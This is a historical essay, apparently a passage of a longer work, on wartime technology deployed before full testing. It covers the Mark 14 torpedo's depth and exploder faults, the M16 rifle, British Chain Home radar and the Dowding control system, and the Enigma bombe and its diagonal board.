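Before the war, the Navy fired only two live torpedoes fitted with the magnetic exploder, both in May 1926 at the old submarine *L-8*. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Smithsonian curator Frank Blazich writes that the first passed under the target without exploding and the second broke it in two. According to ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, another chapter of the Navy's history of the bureau, the first shot sank the submarine. Blazich's version is more convincing because the Naval Submarine League's *A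 New Perspective* describes a photograph of each run, one showing only a trail of bubbles beneath the hull.

One success in two shots is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Both torpedoes were older Mark 10s, which ran at 36 knots, so the trial could not have shown what would happen to the contact trigger at 46 knots. The bureau nevertheless treated the trial as a success and made no more destructive tests of the magnetic exploder before the war.

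Money was one reason. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and the Navy was short of money during the Depression. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to run under the target to avoid damaging either, and nobody measured how far under they went. Fifty live shots would have cost half a million dollars, plus the target ships. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 alone. At $10,000 each, those torpedoes were worth about $14 million.

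The Navy could have tested the contact trigger for much less. In 1943 it found the fault by dropping dummy warheads onto a steel plate, and seven of the first ten exploders failed. At that failure rate, the chance of five exploders in a row working, and the test missing the fault, is about 1 in 400.

Secrecy ruled out most other ways of finding the faults. Until the summer of 1941, the bureau gave the fleet an exploder without the magnetic feature and did not tell crews that the magnetic version existed. It feared that enemies would develop countermeasures, although Britain, Germany and Italy all had magnetic exploders before they went to war. Even the men who built the device at Newport had only a vague idea of what it was. Ships fired torpedoes under targets in exercises, so carrying the magnetic exploder would have tested it many times at no extra cost.

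The bureau did receive warnings. In 1938, destroyers practising off California found that half their torpedoes malfunctioned. Many hit the bottom in 90 feet of water and came up with mud on their noses. The officer the bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud. In 1939 Newport reported unexplained early explosions, and a visiting physicist found four causes in about a week. He also told the bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The head of the bureau ordered corrections, but they were not enough.

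Newport had been the Navy's only torpedo factory since 1923, and New England politicians wanted to keep it that way. Milford thinks this isolation left nobody to ask awkward questions about the design, and the physicist's week at Newport suggests he is right.

### From the fishing net to the new firing pin

Submarine crews began to complain almost immediately. On Christmas Eve 1941, the captain of the USS *Sargo* fired at several ships and missed every time, even with careful final shots. During the same patrol he had the magnetic feature of his exploders disconnected, and got into trouble for it. In late January 1942, after many complaints, the bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, quotes a submarine staff officer who watched the inspection. The officer said the leading expert secretly reversed a torpedo's gyroscope to see whether the crew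 would notice, and they did. The expert found no fault with their procedures but still blamed them in his report. This is only the submariners' side of the story, but the visit led to no further tests of the torpedo by the bureau.

Newport's own tests in October 1941 had already indicated that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. Repeat tests in early 1942 gave the same result, and the bureau informed the whole submarine force at the end of April. The bureau attributed the four feet to the light practice heads. That would explain why the bureau missed the rest of the error, since a pressure recorder could detect the effect of extra weight but not an error it shared with the depth control.

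Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had recently taken command of the submarines in Western Australia, measured the depth himself. On 20 June 1942 his men hung a fishing net in Frenchman's Bay, near Albany, and fired torpedoes through it from 850 yards. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, by a former commander of the submarine force, a torpedo set to run at ten feet made a hole at 25 feet. The bureau objected that Lockwood's practice heads had given the torpedoes the wrong balance. He changed the heads, repeated the test, and found an error of about 11 feet. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then demanded that the bureau investigate, and on 1 August it confirmed an error of ten feet.

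Crews could now compensate by setting their torpedoes to run shallower. But before Lockwood's first test, they had already fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, according to *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017), a newsletter from the Navy's history office.

The argument over the magnetic exploder took longer. On 9 April 1943 the captain of the USS *Tunny* fired all ten tubes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox writes that seven torpedoes would have hit, but they exploded early and did only light damage to one ship. Later that month the bureau itself recommended disconnecting the magnetic feature when a torpedo was set to run at 12 feet or less. In May it instead proposed having the exploder arm after 700 yards rather than 450, with further limits on when crews should use it, but King rejected this.

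Lockwood, who by then commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, told a conference in Washington that if the bureau could not supply torpedoes that worked, someone should design a boat hook for ripping the plates off enemy ships. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to disconnect the magnetic feature, and the next day the bureau asked him why. Most accounts date the order to June, but the bureau's history on ibiblio dates it to 24 July, and Defense Media Network also puts it in July.

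A month later the USS *Tinosa* crippled one of Japan's largest tankers. With the tanker stationary, the *Tinosa*'s captain, Daspit, could take up a perfect position. He fired torpedo after torpedo squarely into its side and heard them hit, but none of these exploded. Accounts of the number of duds range from eight to twelve. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where technicians found nothing obviously wrong with it.

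Lockwood then had torpedoes fired at underwater cliffs on the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe until one failed to explode. A diver attached a line to the live warhead, and technicians took it apart. They found that the firing pin had moved but not hit the cap hard enough. In the drop tests that followed, dummy warheads fell 90 feet onto a plate, reaching about 45 knots, almost the torpedo's speed. When the technicians tilted the plate so that the warheads hit it at an angle, the exploders worked.

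Friction on the guides was proportional to the mass of the moving parts, so the mechanics at Pearl Harbor made the firing pins lighter. The bureau fired torpedoes at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay, reached the same diagnosis, and proposed a stronger spring. The Navy eventually adopted both changes. On 30 September 1943 the USS *Barb* left Pearl Harbor with 20 modified torpedoes.

| Fault | Warning before the war | When the Navy dealt with it | Months into the war |
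|---|---|---|---|
| Running too deep | Muddy practice torpedoes, 1938 | Bureau confirms the error, 1 August 1942 | 8 |
| Exploding early | Failures at Newport, 1939 | Nimitz orders the magnetic feature disconnected, 24 June 1943 | 18 |
| Duds on square hits | Newport has to strengthen the firing spring, late 1930s | Cliff and drop tests, August–September 1943 | 21 |

Nimitz's order did not apply to the submarines in Australia, whose new commander, Ralph Christie, had helped to develop the magnetic exploder. He was dissatisfied with it, but he feared the Navy would abandon the idea if his crews stopped using it too. His crews kept using it for months, until March 1944 by most accounts.

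### The bureau's case

The bureau had reasons for its doubts. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes and others with less than 10%, despite having the same equipment and fighting in the same area, which looks like a difference in skill. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when captains found it hard to judge a target's course or see the result of a shot. The Mark 14 also sank many ships, and the bureau thought it got better results than British or German torpedoes.

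In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor officially reported only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots, with over 600 hits. If those figures had been accurate, and duds had occurred independently, the chance of eight duds in a row would have been less than one in a hundred trillion. A bad batch of exploders might have explained the *Tinosa*'s duds, but not the drop-test results.

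The fleet had supplied these numbers, but the Navy's treatment of its captains had helped make the figures unreliable. The Navy had refused to let them disconnect the magnetic exploder. According to NavWeaps, some did so anyway once they were out of sight of land, so the bureau was judging the exploder partly on reports from men who had secretly disconnected it. Cox writes that these captains then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Superiors also removed several captains from command for poor results, which gave the others good reason to be careful about what they wrote.

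*A New Perspective* defends the bureau by arguing that live tests were expensive, that the bureau later developed much better exploders, and that it also accepted a 50% success rate for the proximity fuze. But the better exploders came too late for the crews of 1942, and the comparison with the fuze is weak. The fuze's 50% came from a larger trial, and its makers kept testing and improving it, whereas the bureau stopped destructive tests of the torpedo exploder after two shots.

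Milford's better point in the bureau's favour is that it responded promptly once someone had identified the fault in the contact trigger. He considers it an exaggeration to say that the fleet solved all three problems alone. The German navy's torpedoes had much the same faults, and its shore establishment reacted in much the same way, but the navy solved the problems faster and court-martialled four senior officers. William Blandy, the head of the American bureau, went no further than a scathing letter to Newport. He wrote that Newport could have done much of this work years earlier, and he banned the adoption of any torpedo device that had not been tested in conditions close to battle.

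### What the delay cost

In 1942, submarine captains in the Pacific claimed 211 sinkings. Japanese records examined after the war showed 109, or one ship for every 13 torpedoes fired. Premature explosions that looked like hits probably account for some of the difference.

By Milford's figures, American submarines sank about 1.4 million tons of merchant shipping up to August 1943, out of roughly 5 million tons they sank in the whole war. They averaged about 67,000 tons a month before the final torpedo repair and 150,000 afterwards. If they had matched the later rate from the start, they would have sunk about 1.7 million more tons by the autumn of 1943. This estimate is probably too high, because the Navy had more submarines and more experienced crews later in the war, although the later rate was also held down because the Navy was running out of targets by 1945.

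Many submariners believed that a reliable torpedo would have shortened the war and saved many American lives. That is plausible, since Japan depended on imports, but nobody has produced a good estimate. Premature explosions also gave away the submarines' positions and may have contributed to the loss of one or two. The Navy could have avoided much of this harm without a better torpedo if someone had been able to tell crews, on the first day of the war, to set the Mark 14 shallower and disconnect its magnetic exploder.

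### The M16 rifle in Vietnam

The M16 had a different problem. The rifle soldiers received was not quite the one the Army had tested. It was a light automatic rifle, originally called the AR-15, that competed with the Army's own M14. Poole (2013), in *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968*, describes how Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara moved decisions about weapons from the armed services to his own office in these years, causing intense friction. The Army therefore had to field a rifle that many of its ordnance officers had not wanted.

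In the usual account, the rifle performed well in early trials with one propellant, and the Army then switched to another that was easier to obtain in bulk. The new propellant made the rifle fire faster and left more residue in its mechanism. The chamber had no chrome lining and corroded in Vietnam's humidity. Many soldiers had no cleaning kit, and some had heard that the rifle hardly needed cleaning. Spent cartridge cases stuck in the chamber during firefights, and a soldier without a cleaning rod had no quick way to push them out.

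A House of Representatives subcommittee investigated in 1967 and strongly criticised the Army's handling of the rifle, including the change of powder. The Army issued cleaning kits and better instructions, slowed the rate of fire with a new buffer, and had the chamber lined with chrome. The M16 became a reliable weapon and stayed in service for decades. People still dispute how much of the trouble came from the powder and how much from the chamber or poor cleaning.

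Each change could seem minor to the people who made it, but a rifle's performance depends on its ammunition. A new powder therefore invalidated some of the earlier test results, just as heavier warheads had invalidated Newport's depth measurements. A developer who updates an AI model after evaluating it has the same problem.

Soldiers could tell when their rifles had jammed, but a submarine captain often could not tell whether a torpedo had run too deep or been badly aimed. In both cases, complaints went to organisations that had approved the design and could blame the user for poor maintenance. Riflemen in Vietnam had no way to compare one powder with another, but their letters to their families helped bring the M16's problems to Congress. Lockwood did not need to go outside the Navy, because he had torpedoes, a fishing net to test them with, and enough rank to do so without asking the bureau.

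## Early radar and the organisation built around it

Chain Home, the line of coastal radar stations that warned Britain of German air raids in 1940, often gave wrong readings. Unlike the American torpedo bureau, which blamed its users when they reported errors, the Royal Air Force (RAF) expected errors and built an organisation to catch them. This organisation is known as the Dowding system, after Sir Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. It is the usual explanation for why Britain got more from poor radar sets than Germany got from good ones. The explanation holds fairly well for daytime raids, but at night the organisation failed until it had better sets.

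### How a station located an aircraft

A Chain Home station sent out a burst of radio waves 25 times a second from aerials hung between 360-foot steel towers. The burst spread over a wide sector of sky, like a floodlight, and any aircraft there reflected a tiny part of it. A receiver showed each echo as a notch in a bright line across a cathode-ray tube, and the notch's position showed how long the echo had taken to return. Radio waves take about 11 microseconds to travel a mile and back, so an echo after 540 microseconds came from an aircraft about 50 miles away. Robert Watson-Watt, who led the work, put the error in range at about a mile, even for aircraft 100 miles away or more (*British Radar in WW2*, 1945).

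*The Chain Home radar system* (Neale, 1985) describes how the operator found an aircraft's bearing by comparing its echo in two crossed aerials, one running north to south and the other east to west. Watson-Watt thought the bearing was accurate to about two degrees at 100 miles, or three and a half miles to either side. However, an aircraft due west of the station gave the same reading as one due east. Neale explains that the operator told them apart by switching in a reflector behind the aerials and watching whether the echo grew or shrank.

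Height was harder to measure. The station compared the echo in two aerials, one at 215 feet and one at 95. Each received the wave twice, once directly and once after it had bounced off the ground, and the two parts combined differently in the two aerials. The ratio of the signals therefore depended on θ, the aircraft's angle above the horizon, and a calculator worked out the height in feet as

h = 5,280 × (R sin θ + R² / 10,000),

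where R is the range in miles and the second term allows for the curve of the Earth. An aircraft 60 miles away at an angle of 2 degrees is flying at about 13,000 feet. If the angle is wrong by a quarter of a degree, the height is wrong by about 1,400 feet, and Watson-Watt's own estimate of the usual error was 1,500.

The method relied on the ground reflecting radio waves, so the ground should have been flat for about a mile in front of the aerials, but at many sites it wasn't. After building a station, engineers had an autogyro fly around it at known heights and recorded the errors in the readings. They wired the corrections for each direction into the calculator, which the operators called the "fruit machine" (Neale describes the wiring).

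Operators counted aircraft by watching the echo flicker. The echo from two aircraft close together swelled and vanished slowly, while the echo from three varied faster and did not vanish. Watson-Watt claimed that experienced operators, many of them from the Women's Auxiliary Air Force, could estimate the size of formations of up to 150 aircraft to within 10%. He was describing his own invention and its best operators, and a beginner would have done much worse.

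The stations had poor coverage below about 2 degrees of elevation, or roughly 3,900 feet at a range of 20 miles. A second kind of station, Chain Home Low, filled this gap with a narrower beam on a shorter wavelength. Neither kind covered the country behind it, because the designers had suppressed the signal inland to keep echoes from aircraft over England from obscuring those from approaching aircraft. Once raiders had crossed the coast, the RAF depended on volunteers with field glasses and telephones to track them.

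### The case for the third best

Radio engineers knew in 1935 that shorter wavelengths would give finer beams and smaller aerials, but nobody in Britain could generate them with enough power. Watson-Watt chose longer waves and parts that were already available. He later argued that the forces should get the third-best design in the meantime, because "the second best comes too late, the best never comes" (quoted in Glueckstein, 2022).

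The dates support him. The first Chain Home Low station opened in December 1939, three months after the war began. The first centimetre-wave set for night fighters flew in February 1941, five months after the crisis of the Battle of Britain. If the Air Ministry had waited for either design, it would have entered the war without a working chain, and its controllers would have had no radar reports to practise with.

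But the slogan doesn't set a limit on how bad a third-best design can be. The Mark 14 torpedo was also ready in time, but it had serious defects. The RAF could easily check Chain Home's errors by flying one of its own aircraft past a station, and it could correct many of them without rebuilding the set. Watson-Watt also admitted that he had followed this policy unconsciously and only put it into words later, so it may make his decisions look more orderly than they were. He didn't regard every crude feature as a compromise, either. He insisted that he would have chosen floodlighting even if he could have made a powerful beam, since the first need was to watch the whole coast all the time.

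### Rehearsing without radar at Biggin Hill

In 1936 the RAF had almost no radar to practise with. According to an operator's account in *Radar Personalities*, visiting dignitaries at its first big demonstration that year could hear the engines of the "enemy" flying boats just as the first weak echoes appeared. The transmitter was short of power, but the station did better within days.

Before the radar sets were ready, Henry Tizard, the chemist who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence, wanted to test whether fighters could find a bomber if someone on the ground told them roughly where it was. The RAF began trying this in August 1936 at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent. Officers in an operations room used the wind and the positions and speeds of the bomber and fighters to work out a course, which they radioed to the fighters.

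According to Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'*, the bombers at first flew straight, at an agreed height from a known starting point, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. Once the bombers could turn freely, each turn required a new calculation, and the fighters sometimes missed them altogether. By April 1937, controllers had brought fighters within three miles of the bomber in 17 of 20 runs (85%) while it changed height, speed and course. With so few runs, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The RAF was also using unrealistically slow bombers.

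The officers had first considered using a machine for these calculations but decided that a practised person could do better by eye. Controllers later used a rule usually credited to Tizard. The controller drew a line between the fighter and the bomber. If the bomber's course made an angle of, for example, 40 degrees with that line, he directed the fighter to fly at 40 degrees to it from the other end, on the same side. If their speeds were equal, the two tracks formed an isosceles triangle and the aircraft met at its tip. If the bomber turned, the controller drew a new line.

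Campbell's archival evidence includes a meeting on 21 April 1937 which noted that the trials had not yet had any radar. The RAF was therefore working out how to use radar reports before it could get them. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study written for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes the trials as including a radar station, but Campbell's evidence is better. According to the study, the trials were supposed to last a few months but went on for two years, because the procedures for sorting out contradictory reports, plotting raids and assigning fighters to them all turned out to be inadequate.

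Campbell thinks Dowding has had too much of the credit. She may be partial, because her father, Sholto Douglas, arranged the trials for the Air Ministry, but the record does show that many people contributed. Dowding complained in December 1937 that he had come across the plans for the next round of trials by chance.

### One raid through the system

Suppose a hundred German bombers set out for Kent in August 1940, and two stations detect them. At each station the operator measures the range, bearing and height and estimates the number of aircraft. She uses the reflector to check that they are in front of the station. The fruit machine corrects the height for the local ground and converts the range and bearing into a map reference. The operator or a colleague then reports the result by telephone.

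The line runs to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, north-west of London. One station has reported a hundred aircraft and the other seventy, at positions a few miles apart. The filter room's staff must decide whether this is one raid or two. Ranges are usually more reliable than bearings, so if the stations are well apart, the staff can draw an arc at the measured range from each and see where the arcs cross. They also check for friendly aircraft, some of which carry a device that returns a coded echo. Then they pass on a single track without the conflicting reports.

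The operations room next door displays the track and sends it to the regional groups, which choose the squadrons, and to the sectors, which control those squadrons in the air. Tracks used to get lost as raids passed between sections of the map. Scientists watching the air exercises of summer 1939 noticed this and recommended giving one officer the sole job of keeping the tracks continuous. When the bombers cross the coast, the Observer Corps takes over and can correct the count and height by sight.

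A plot could travel from a radar station to a sector in as little as four minutes, but in that time a bomber cruising at 214 miles per hour flew 14 miles. The sector controller therefore had to estimate the raid's current position. He located his own fighters by taking bearings on their radio signals, then gave them a course. Over the last few miles, the pilots searched for the enemy by eye.

Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day* gives that cruising speed for the Heinkel 111 of 1937 and says that fighters standing ready needed at least seven minutes to take off and another ten to climb. If a station detected the raid at 100 miles and the controller ordered the fighters up as soon as he had the plot, the timetable would be as follows.

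| Event | Minutes since detection | Bombers' distance from the station (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Station detects the raid | 0 | 100 |
| Plot reaches the sector | 4 | 86 |
| Fighters have taken off | 11 | 61 |
| Fighters reach the bombers' height | 21 | 25 |

In this example the fighters have seven minutes to spare before the bombers reach the coast. Each further minute of delay would reduce the warning by as much as taking 3.6 miles off the radar's range. If the plot took fifteen minutes to arrive, the station would need a range of about 139 miles to give the fighters the same margin.

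### Barking Creek and Pearl Harbor

The system's first serious failure came on 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war. In the usual account, someone mistakenly reported enemy aircraft over Essex, and the RAF sent up fighters to investigate. A Chain Home station then plotted some of these fighters out over the sea when they were actually inland of the station.

The flaw in the bearings would have this effect if the reflector or the operator's check failed. A fighter flying east towards the coast, and so approaching the station from inland, would appear on the map as a raider approaching from the sea. If controllers sent up more fighters to meet it, those would also appear as raiders and seem to confirm the first report. Spitfires eventually shot down two Hurricanes and killed one of the pilots, Montague Hulton-Harrop. The RAF nicknamed the episode the Battle of Barking Creek.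 People still argue over how much to blame the radar, the controllers and the pilots.

Filtering offered little protection here, because it was meant to combine several reports into one convincing track. The exercises of that summer were also unlikely to have exposed the problem, because in an exercise there is always a real raid to find. But the mistake was obvious afterwards, because the wreckage was in England and the Hurricanes were clearly British. By the time the heavy raids began in the summer of 1940, the RAF could identify its own fighters by their radio signals.

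On 7 December 1941 an American radar set at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii, detected the Japanese aircraft heading for Pearl Harbor. They were close to the set's maximum range of 150 miles, and the operators tracked them for almost half an hour. The operators reported the contact to an information centre near the harbour, which existed to plot such reports and direct fighters. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, only two people were on duty there, and the senior officer had stood only one watch before. No fighter controllers or liaison officers were present.

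The officer assumed that the echo came from a flight of American B-17 bombers and did not telephone the fighter wing. He had little to check this against, because the Army had no device for identifying friendly aircraft, no fixed approach lanes for them, and no system for reporting their movements. A call might not have put many fighters in the air, because the wing was not ready to take off quickly, but it would probably have given ships and shore batteries time to man their guns.

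The Opana radar set worked better that morning than many Chain Home stations did in 1940, but its users had not yet worked out who should talk to whom. The operators reported the approaching aircraft, but nobody who received the report had the job of questioning the reassuring explanation for it.

### Germany's better sets

According to the Pentagon study, German radar in 1939 had finer resolution and sturdier construction than any other country's. Germany's main early-warning set, the Freya, used a wavelength of 2.4 metres, while Chain Home's was 10 metres or more. German engineers had also been the first to explore centimetre waves systematically, but they stopped because they were short of staff and of powerful enough valves.

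The German navy had developed the Freya radar and kept it secret from the air force. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, found out about it at a demonstration in July 1938 and was furious. The navy told him that his service could invent its own. The air force bought Freya sets anyway but treated them as a way to use fewer ground observers. It connected the sets to the observers' telephone network, which was too slow and had too few lines for the air force to use the radar well.

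Each German air district defended its own targets, and there was no filter room. At night a controller would send fighters to where he expected the British bombers. Observers on the ground heard the fighters' engines and reported them, so he sent up more fighters, and the fighters and anti-aircraft guns fired at their own side. Much the same loop occurred at Barking Creek, but in Germany it kept happening. Germany did not put its whole air defence under one headquarters until February 1944.

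But the German system could work when the task was simple. On the second day of the war, radar detected British bombers approaching the port of Wilhelmshaven, but the fighters were only just taking off as the bombers left for home. When the British came back on 18 December 1939, the defenders acted on the warning in time, and more than half of the bombers were lost. One formation heading for one port in daylight required little filtering, far less than a country needs when it faces several raids at once.

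The comparison with Britain is also a little unfair. Germany's air defence was worse organised partly because Germany was attacking in 1940 and its leaders did not expect to need a national system.

### Whether the organisation mattered more than the radar

*Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* (Clark, 1997) calls radar's pivotal role in the Battle of Britain a myth. Two German decisions certainly helped the British. Attacks on airfields were doing serious damage until September, when the Luftwaffe turned to London. This gave the airfields time to recover and controllers a single target to defend. German crews also stopped bombing the radar stations, because quick repairs and mobile spare sets made the attacks seem useless. Still, the German fighter commander Adolf Galland thought that radar and the control network gave the British an extraordinary advantage from the start.

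The following winter is a better test, because the RAF kept the same organisation while conditions changed. Tizard had predicted that if the RAF succeeded by day, the Germans would bomb at night. During a raid on Birmingham in November 1940, a hundred British fighters were in the air, but the Germans lost only one aircraft, to an accident. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 night sorties for each bomber it shot down.

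The system could bring a fighter only to within a few miles of its target. In daylight the pilot could then see the formation, but at night he usually had to be about a hundred yards away. Even the most skilled work in the filter room could not make the system that precise. Night fighters began to carry small radar sets of their own, but these had a range of two and a half to four miles, so someone still had to guide the fighters close.

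The solution was a new ground radar with a rotating beam and a map-like display on which aircraft appeared as bright spots. One controller could watch a bomber and guide a fighter towards it until the fighter's own radar picked up the target. With these sets, a better airborne radar and new methods of control, the number of sorties per bomber shot down fell to 47. The British shot down 435 night raiders in 1941, 357 of them from April onwards. Better weather and more experienced crews probably explain some of this, but a fourfold improvement is hard to explain without the equipment.

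Both the equipment and the organisation mattered, but for night interceptions the new radar sets took over some of the organisation's work. The controller could now see the raid on a screen, so he no longer depended on a chain of telephone calls that left each plot four minutes old. At the end of 1940, according to a Fighter Command despatch in The Gazette, the RAF also began to decentralise filtering by splitting its single filter room among the regional groups.

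A stronger objection is that Britain had years of peace to prepare. Watson-Watt proposed his system in February 1935, five and a half years before the main battle, and radar had little to do in the first ten months of the war. Much of the organisation was older still. *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) traces its origins to the First World War, when London's defenders were learning to collect and use reports of German raids. Chain Home was probably still immature in September 1939 by the definition used for these cases, but by August 1940 the RAF knew a great deal about how it tended to fail. Its success that summer is therefore weak support for rushing a device into a war that has already begun.

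The British Army worked on radar for anti-aircraft guns in the same years without building a comparable organisation, so time alone was not enough. The War Office did not want scientists mixing with serving officers or advising on how to use what they had built. Nobody had worked out how to get the radar's readings to the guns, so the gunners had to improvise links during the first month of the Battle of Britain. In autumn 1940 they fired more than 6,000 shells for each aircraft they destroyed. The early radar sets were partly responsible, since the first model could not measure an aircraft's elevation at all. By spring 1942, with new radar-directed guns and searchlights, the number of shells had dropped to 1,830 per aircraft.

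The US Navy had much less time, and it borrowed from the British. In August 1941 it authorised a room on every aircraft carrier for plotting radar reports, and later that year it set up schools that taught British procedures to fighter controllers. In February 1942, eleven weeks after Pearl Harbor, radar on the carrier *Lexington* warned of Japanese bombers near Rabaul, and American fighters destroyed them well before they reached the ships.

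The Navy took longer to learn to fight other ships at night. It had more and better radar than the Japanese, but it suffered heavy losses in five night battles off Guadalcanal between August and November 1942. In January 1943 it gave its ships combat information centres, where officers combined reports from radar, lookouts and other sources. Armed forces can build such an organisation during a war, but the Navy took more than a year and lost ships and crews while it was learning.

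## Codebreaking machines and answers that could be checked

The bombe was a machine that helped British codebreakers find the daily settings of the Enigma, Germany's main military cipher machine. In 1940 a new bombe first ran three or four hours after delivery, according to *Historical background*, an edited version of the bombe section's end-of-war report. Issuing a torpedo or a radar set after so little testing could have got people killed, but a faulty bombe mostly wasted time. A clerk could spot a wrong setting within minutes because it turned the rest of a message into gibberish.

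### How a guessed phrase tests the settings

When an Enigma operator typed a letter of a message, current passed through a plugboard, which swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three rotors, wheels with 26 contacts on each side joined by scrambled wiring. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and the plugboard to light a lamp, and an assistant wrote down the letter it showed. The right-hand rotor moved one place with every key, so typing O eight times might produce QMPWAJYR. This defeated the old method of counting letters because, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Solving the Enigma* explains, all the cipher letters tended to appear about equally often.

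The Germans normally changed the settings every day. An army operator put in three rotors from a set of five, which allowed 60 rotor orders, and each order had 26³ = 17,576 starting positions. The plugboard, which swapped ten pairs of letters, had about 150 trillion arrangements. The recipient recovered the German by typing the cipher text into an identical machine, so if an Enigma in a given position turned E into A, it also had to turn A into E. The reflector prevented any letter from turning into itself.

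The codebreakers at Bletchley Park, north-west of London, started with a crib, a guess at part of the original German. Many German messages were repetitive enough to make such guesses possible. According to Copeland's *Enigma*, one station sent the same confirmation every evening that it had lit its beacons as ordered. To find where a crib belonged, the codebreakers slid it along the cipher text and ruled out every position where a letter would have turned into itself. With a 25-letter crib, this eliminates about 62% of the wrong positions.

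Alan Turing, the mathematician who designed the bombe, illustrated his method with the crib KEINE ZUSAETZE ZUM VORBERIQT ("no additions to preliminary report"). Four of its letters are enough to show how the method worked.

| Position in the message | Guessed German letter | Cipher letter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | E | A |
| 5 | E | A |
| 10 | E | I |
| 23 | I | A |

Positions 2 and 5 both link E with A, which makes a closed loop. Positions 5, 23 and 10 make another loop, from E to A to I and back to E. The codebreakers drew these links in a diagram called a menu.

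Suppose the plugboard swapped E with an unknown letter x, and A with an unknown letter y. When the operator typed E at position 2, the plugboard changed it to x, the rotors changed x to y, and the plugboard changed y to A. The same thing happened at position 5. Since the rotors also work in reverse, putting x through them at position 2, and then the result through them at position 5, must give x again. If some other letter comes out, E would need two partners on the plugboard, so either the rotor setting or the guess about x must be wrong.

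This test required a guess about only one letter on the plugboard, so the codebreakers did not have to search its 150 million million arrangements. To carry out the test, Turing connected replica Enigmas without plugboards into one chain for each loop. A motor moved the rotors through all 17,576 positions, and the machine stopped when the letter fed into the chains came out of every chain unchanged.

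### How many false stops to expect

Most stops were false. For each rotor order there are 17,576 rotor positions and 26 guesses for E's partner, which makes 26⁴, or 456,976, combinations. A wrong combination passes each loop by luck about once in 26 times. With c independent loops, the expected number of false stops per rotor order is therefore

26⁴ × (1/26)^c = 26^(4−c).

| Loops | False stops per rotor order | False stops for all 60 orders |
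|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,576 | 1,054,560 |
| 2 | 676 | 40,560 |
| 3 | 26 | 1,560 |
| 4 | 1 | 60 |

The loops have to be independent. In the example, positions 2, 23 and 10 also form a loop, but it adds nothing because it must close whenever the other two do.

*Turing's Treatise on Enigma* (Turing, 1999), a manual that Turing wrote in 1940, gives the same formula, multiplied by a factor for a later improvement to the machine. The formula is approximate. For menus with three loops it predicts 26 stops per rotor order, but Weinbaum, in *Action This Day*, found about 30 in simulations, partly because the Enigma does not scramble letters completely at random.

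### The first bombe and the diagonal board

The first bombe, Victory, arrived on 14 or 18 March 1940, depending on the source. It was out of action for only 42 hours in its first 14 months, so breakdowns explain little of its disappointing results. *Enter Turing and Welchman* explains that the machine needed a menu with at least three loops, which few cribs provided, and still produced too many stops.

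Victory was also slow because it tested one guess for E's partner at a time, and each guess needed a complete run through the rotor positions. The electronics company Pye was working on a device to test all 26 guesses at once, but it was not ready. The National Museum of Computing's *Bombe Speed* gives 10.4 minutes as the shortest time for a full run on later bombes. Even at that speed, 26 runs would have taken four and a half hours for each rotor order and 11 days for all 60 orders. Victory could test several orders at once if the loops were short, but it worked on naval messages, and the German navy chose its three rotors from eight, which allowed 336 orders.

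Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, greatly reduced both problems with wiring called the diagonal board. It used the fact that the plugboard swapped letters in pairs, so if E's partner was X, then X's partner was E. The board was a 26-by-26 grid of contacts. The contact in row E and column X stood for the guess that the plugboard joined E to X. Welchman wired it to the contact in row X and column E, and did the same for every other pair. The replica Enigmas supplied the remaining connections, each linking two plugboard pairings that implied each other at the rotor position being tested.

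The operators put a current into one contact in row E, which represented a guess at E's partner, and the current spread to every pairing that the guess implied. At a wrong rotor position, it usually reached all 26 contacts in the row. Each possible partner for E then implied all the others, which was a contradiction, so the machine moved on. At the right position, the true partner had no connection to the false ones, so its contact was either the only live one in the row or the only dead one. Relays detected this odd contact and stopped the machine.

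This arrangement tested all 26 guesses in about a tenth of a second, and Turing realised that it did the job Pye's engineers were still working on. It also made better use of the crib, because deductions about one letter now led to deductions about others even when the menu had no loops. Carter's *From Bombe 'stops' to Enigma keys* reports how many stops two menus produced on a computer emulation of the bombe, and these counts closely match Turing's formula.

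| Menu | False stops per rotor order without the board | With the board, by Turing's formula | With the board, in Carter's emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 letters, no loops | 456,976 | 43 | 40 |
| 14 letters, one loop | 17,576 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

For a menu of 14 letters, the diagonal board removed all but about one in 10,000 false stops. With eight letters, it left about one in 11, so the codebreakers still needed fairly long cribs.

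The first bombe with a diagonal board, named Agnus, started work on 8 August 1940, less than five months after Victory. Copeland notes that bombes without the board could still have succeeded against German networks whose messages supplied enough loops, but would have needed more machine time.

### What it took to check a stop

A stop gave the codebreakers a rotor order, a rotor position and a partner for one letter. Checkers then worked out the partners of the other letters on the menu and looked for contradictions, such as A and D both being paired with H. One checker could comfortably handle about four stops in the 15 to 20 minutes a run took, so Bletchley tried to avoid menus that would produce more than about four stops per rotor order.

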